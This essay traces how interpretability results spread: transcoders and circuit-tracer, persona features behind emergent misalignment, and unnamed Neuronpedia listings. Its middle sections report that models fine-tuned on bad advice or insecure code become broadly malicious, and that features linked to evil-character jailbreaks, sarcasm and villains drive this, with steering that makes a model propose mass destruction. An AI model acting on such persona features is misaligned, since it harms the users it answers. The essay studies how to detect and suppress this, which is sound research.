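Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski were fellows in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, and teams like theirs usually leave orphaned results. But theirs had unusually good connections. Their co-author Neel Nanda leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, and they thank Joshua Batson, an Anthropic researcher, in their paper for inspiring the work. Later in the summer of 2024, DeepMind included transcoders for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 in Gemma Scope, and Nanda was also an author of the Gemma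 Scope paper.

### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic used transcoders to trace how a model arrives at a particular answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can contribute to the output of every later MLP. They then drew attribution graphs, each showing which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt. A companion paper applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, singled out its finding that the model uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

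To calculate the graph, the researchers run the prompt normally, then hold fixed the attention patterns and the factors that rescale activations between layers. Each feature's score before its own nonlinear step is then a weighted sum of the features and words that came before it, so the program can compute every direct influence exactly. The transcoders don't imitate the MLPs perfectly, so the graph also has error nodes that represent the difference. If most of the influence on an answer comes from error nodes, the graph explains little.

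Outsiders couldn't rerun the experiments in these papers because both models are private. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) addressed this about two months later, on 29 May. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski of the Anthropic Fellows programme had written a free library called circuit-tracer. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, built a web page where people could draw graphs without writing code. The first Gemma graphs used DeepMind's transcoders from Gemma Scope.

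*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) tested whether results from Anthropic's private models also hold in Gemma 2 2B. Anthropic had found that when a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", features for Texas become active as an intermediate step. Hanna and colleagues drew the graph for Gemma and also found Texas features. They then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the sentence, drew a new graph and found features for California.

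To check that the Texas features mattered, they multiplied those features' activations by −4 on the Dallas prompt and raised the California features to ten times their value on the Oakland prompt. They made both changes only in layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. This is good evidence that Gemma represents the state as a separate step. They used newly trained cross-layer transcoders for this experiment, but used the transcoders from Gemma Scope for a second experiment, in which suppressing Spanish features turned Spanish output into English.

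The library made findings easier to extend in several ways. An earlier open tool for finding circuits needed a set of prompts and a measure of success, whereas circuit-tracer works from a single prompt. Gemma 2 2B runs on a free Google Colab machine, and the largest model Hanna and colleagues tested had 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source work. The web address of each annotated graph records which features the user selected, grouped and named, so other people can open the graph and see how that user interpreted it.

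### Later extensions

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint post of replications and extensions, with Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues among its main contributors. Four teams divided up the work of training and comparing eleven types of transcoder (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). The collaboration also produced free cross-layer transcoders for two small models, and EleutherAI released training software for people with little GPU memory. Separately, in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire tested circuit tracing on a mechanism that researchers already understood, so the results could be checked.

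The tool also became less dependent on particular models. At first it worked only with models that somebody had added to the TransformerLens library. In January 2026, Chanin and colleagues announced a version that uses NNsight and accepts any language model in Hugging Face's Transformers library, if the user writes a short file listing where the model's parts are. Hanna had worked on this version with Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman of NDIF and David Chanin. In practice the choice of models is still limited, because a graph requires a transcoder for every MLP, and someone has to train those. By May 2026, the library was also available on PyPI as an ordinary Python package, *circuit-tracer*.

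The most substantial extension came from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. Standard attribution graphs treat attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why the model moved information from one word to another. OpenMOSS added a sparse replacement for attention, called Lorsa, alongside the transcoders. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reported that by April 2026 Neuronpedia could draw the combined graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. A user can click on an attention feature and see which pair of features led it to connect two words.

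The same post describes contributions from less well-connected people. Michael Kenney, whose background is in the physical sciences and machine learning, wrote a program that uses a technique from systems biology to look for recurring patterns of connections in attribution graphs. It loads any graph in Neuronpedia's format. A researcher from Meta helped add support for another type of transcoder so that others could load the ones his team had trained.

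*Cross-Layer Transcoders are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, the result of a one-week project, also describes a weakness in the method. It uses a small artificial model whose true computation is known, and shows that a cross-layer transcoder can represent a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. The transcoder still reproduces the model's behaviour but leaves out the intermediate steps, and the usual penalty on active features encourages this. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, though per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes gave very different explanations of the same behaviour. The weakness doesn't undermine the Dallas result, because the intermediate step did appear there and changing it changed the answer. But a graph with no intermediate step isn't good evidence that the model skips one.

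### Hosting or laboratory interest?

Shared infrastructure deserves less credit for the success of transcoders than it might seem, because later researchers reused the method but not the original files. Dunefsky and Chlenski's files are on Neuronpedia, where people all over the world are drawing graphs two years later. But the list of ready-made transcoders that Hanna and colleagues published in 2025 doesn't include those originals. It includes DeepMind's for Gemma 2 and new ones the team had trained for Llama and Qwen.

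Anthropic didn't need public hosting to take the next step either. It trained its own transcoders on its own models, and Batson had been interested in the idea before the 2024 paper. It then paid two fellows to build an open version and, as Lin recalls, spent significant time helping other organisations implement the method properly. Few small teams can count on that kind of help. If no large laboratory had cared about transcoders, the GPT-2 files would probably still be on Neuronpedia, with far fewer people using the idea.

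Laboratory interest is the better explanation for why the idea survived, but hosting better explains why people outside the laboratories could work on it so soon. Gemma Scope gave Hanna and Piotrowski transcoders for a modern open-weight model from the start. They could have trained their own, as they did for other models, but the release would presumably have taken longer. For someone like Kenney, the hosted graphs were essential, because his program analyses graphs but doesn't make them. A single case can't confirm these explanations, since we can't know what would have happened in 2025 without Gemma Scope.

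### Persona features in a closed model

The second result is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. OpenAI had access to the model's activations and could look for the cause.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that the effect doesn't depend on code. Training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance or several other subjects also made it broadly malicious. They then trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o and used it to compare the model before and after this training.

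They ran both versions on 44 prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased. They steered the model with each of the top 1,000, kept those with the strongest effect on misalignment, and read the texts that activated them. Ten features remained. Number 10 on the list responds to offensive speech by morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model malicious, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm.

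Wang and colleagues call number 10 the "toxic persona" feature. They suggest that the model learned to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the unpleasant ones because they are likely to give such advice. Across the models they tested, the change in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which the usual test found no misalignment. If that holds more generally, developers could use the feature as an early warning.

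Outsiders can't rerun any of this. GPT-4o's weights are private, so even if the SAE were published, they would have no activations to run it on. The name "number 10" wouldn't help them find the feature either, because it gives the feature's rank in one comparison, not its position in the SAE. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* was nevertheless published in the proceedings of ICLR 2026, a leading conference.

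OpenAI could easily extend the finding because all five conditions for doing so were still in place inside the company, though not outside it. In *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, OpenAI's Tom Dupré la Tour used the same SAE to look instead for features that had weakened. The one that weakened most is strongly active where the assistant's reply begins. Strengthening it again reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models without making their answers incoherent.

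### Arditi's search in open-weight models

Andy Arditi, another Anthropic fellow, had been looking for similar features in open-weight models in May 2025. He stopped when he learned about OpenAI's work, and later published his findings in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025). He calls the post a partial replication. In one way it is stronger evidence than a planned replication, because he started the project before he knew OpenAI's results. But he wrote it up afterwards, when he knew which similarities to point out.

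He used a public dataset of bad medical advice that other researchers had assembled to make the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B misaligned. He trained the SAEs with a modified version of dictionary_learning, a free library by Samuel Marks and two colleagues. Most of the SAEs' training text came from the Pile, the collection used to train the Pythia models.

| | Wang and colleagues | Arditi |
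|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B |
| Features in each SAE | 2.1 million | 131,072 |
| Tokens used to train each SAE | About 100 billion | 500 million |
| Training text | General text only | 70% general text, 30% chats, about 0.5% misaligned examples |
| Where they measured the change | Across the whole prompt | At the last token before the reply |
| Bad training data | Insecure code and wrong advice on eight subjects | Bad medical advice |

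Arditi also found the features differently. He used difference-in-means, subtracting the original model's average activations from the misaligned model's on the same prompts. He then took the 200 features whose directions had the highest cosine similarity to the result. To see which of these affected behaviour, he steered the model with each one while it answered 32 multiple-choice questions, such as whether to return a lost wallet. Finally, he chose ten features per model by hand, from layer 11 of Llama and layer 15 of Qwen.

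Several of the features resemble OpenAI's. Feature 87,027 in Llama responds to jailbreaks that tell the model to play an evil character, and steering with it makes the model propose mass destruction. Another Llama feature responds to prompts that ask for an "AntiGPT" that does the opposite of what it should. The Qwen model has features for sarcasm and for fictional villains. Removing all ten features made both misaligned models give fewer misaligned answers, and the models remained coherent. Some misalignment was left, so the features are only part of the cause.

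One result fits OpenAI's account less well. Many of the features also became stronger in a model trained on good medical advice, though usually by less than in the model trained on bad advice. This surprised Arditi, who suggested, with very little confidence, that chat training suppresses these features and any further training releases them a little. In OpenAI's experiments, the toxic persona feature had separated good and bad models perfectly, but a developer who wanted to use persona features as an alarm in a small open model would need to set the threshold carefully.

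A reader asked whether the results would be the same after another training run. Arditi trained each model on the medical data with three random seeds and reported in the comments that 145 of the top 200 features were the same in all three Llama runs, including all ten of the chosen ones. For Qwen, 158 of the top 200 were the same, including only five of the chosen ten. This is reassuring about variation between medical training runs, particularly for Llama, but the SAEs were the same each time. New SAEs might well have divided up the activations differently, as Paulo and Belrose found with Pythia.

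### What a stranger can and can't check

In both studies, harmful training strengthened features for unpleasant characters, and these features affected behaviour. Nobody can confirm that Llama's evil character and GPT-4o's toxic persona are the same in any stricter sense, because the models have different activations and the SAEs have different directions. Outsiders also can't check the early-warning result at 5% bad data in GPT-4o, or whether OpenAI overlooked a problem in its measurements. They can test whether the claim holds in other models, but a failure there wouldn't show that the original result was wrong.

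Arditi's version, by contrast, is something a stranger can pick up. He released the code and SAEs, and Decode Research added them to Neuronpedia in September 2025, with a page for steering with the relevant features. They were still there in July 2026. But several details could mislead a newcomer:

- The language model that wrote the descriptions of the features saw examples from both chats and general text, while the dashboards show only general text. A correct description of a jailbreak feature may therefore look wrong.
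- Arditi, in *Finding Misaligned Persona Features in Open-Weight Models*, as Neuronpedia hosts it, has an SAE with the architecture "standard", whereas the original post describes the BatchTopK type. This may be only a default label, but someone who relied on it could load the SAE with the wrong rule for deciding which features are active.
- The weights are in Arditi's personal Hugging Face account, which he could rename or delete.

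Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn extended the idea in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), which compared four open-weight models before and after harmful training. Features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, while features for safety and the assistant's identity became weaker. The weakening agrees with Dupré la Tour's finding about GPT-4o. Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases and brought misaligned models back to nearly normal.

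They then searched a million web documents from an open training corpus for text connected with the harmful features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This supports OpenAI's suggestion that the characters come from the original training text. No outsider could have run this search for GPT-4o, because OpenAI hasn't published the model's training data. The Bonn study shows that the idea can be extended, but it isn't evidence that new people used Arditi's files.

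### Two listings without names

In October 2026, Neuronpedia still credited two releases to "Under Peer Review". One is a set of SAEs for Pythia-70M, and the other is titled "Attention SAE Research Paper". The authors probably left their names off because a conference was reviewing their papers anonymously, and nobody updated the page afterwards.

The Pythia SAEs most likely belong to *Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Samuel Marks, Can Rager and colleagues, which used SAE features to trace how models handle grammar and gender bias. The attention SAEs most likely belong to *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), by Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski and colleagues. The listings don't confirm either match. If the first match is right, the review ended long ago, because *Sparse Feature Circuits* appeared at ICLR in 2025.

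Someone who finds an interesting feature in the Pythia SAEs can open its dashboard, but because the entry is missing a name, they can't use the list to find the paper, its code or anyone who could answer a question. They also can't give proper credit. Correcting the entry would take a minute, but the authors have moved on to other work, and Lin and his few colleagues have 35 releases to look after.

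The dashboards for the Pythia SAEs still worked in September 2026, but that doesn't show that the SAE files load or that the original code runs. A stranger could test the files fairly quickly on an ordinary laptop, because Pythia-70M is small. They would download the weights listed on a dashboard, run one of the dashboard's example texts through the model, and compare the activations with the stored ones. If these matched, the model, the SAE and the loading code would all be right.

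It is also hard to tell how many later studies used these particular SAEs. Researchers who cite *Sparse Feature Circuits* may have loaded the Pythia SAEs, used the team's software or only borrowed the idea, and a citation count doesn't distinguish between these uses. For example, Hanna and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hanna and Aaron Mueller as a successful use of feature circuits, but the citation doesn't show which SAEs the study used. A proper count would require searching each citing paper's code for the SAE file names.

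The team's software and ideas clearly did spread, so its work has had considerable influence even if nobody ever opens the Pythia SAE files again. Marks and Mueller wrote dictionary_learning, the library that Arditi adapted for his persona SAEs, with a third author. *Sparse Feature Circuits* also came with the earlier open tool that circuit-tracer improved on, and Hanna had worked with Mueller before he wrote circuit-tracer. Neither Arditi's project nor circuit-tracer needed the Pythia SAEs.

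### Why these cases are a biased sample

In all three histories, the methods and software were reused more widely than the first set of files. Preserving files is still important. Hanna and Piotrowski relied on Gemma Scope's files for their first release, and Arditi's SAEs are the only part of his project that a stranger could not recreate from the description. The original transcoders were for GPT-2 and Pythia, so researchers had good reasons to train new ones for better models.

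The three cases aren't independent either. Jack Lindsey was a lead author of Anthropic's work on attribution graphs, and he mentored Hanna, Piotrowski and Arditi. The same fellowship programme paid for circuit-tracer and for the persona SAEs, and Decode Research hosted both. The three histories may reflect the circumstances of one well-connected group more than how small-team research usually fares.

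A more basic problem is that we can follow only results that left a trail. If a project's files disappeared in 2024 and nobody cited it, we have no Neuronpedia entry or later paper to find it by. Even the neglected SAEs in the third case belong to influential researchers and survive on a well-known site. Negative results are especially likely to be missing. If Arditi had found no persona features in Llama, he might not have written up the abandoned project.

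An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that 100 small teams publish SAEs in one year, that 50 put them on Neuronpedia and 50 on a university web page, and that large laboratories adopt four from each group. The success rate is 8% in both groups, so hosting made no difference. Anyone who studies only the eight successes, without the 92 failures, can't see this and could tell a convincing story about how Neuronpedia helped the four it hosted.

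A fair test would choose the papers before anyone knew what became of them. Someone could take every interpretability paper from a 2024 workshop, try to load its files and run its code, and search later papers for signs of direct reuse. AI agents could now do much of the rerunning. Lin and colleagues report that Zach Goldfine, who was still learning interpretability through the ARENA course, has already built a system that uses agents to replicate interpretability papers on new models. His first draft replication tested a recent Anthropic paper, which already had plenty of readers, on six open-weight models.
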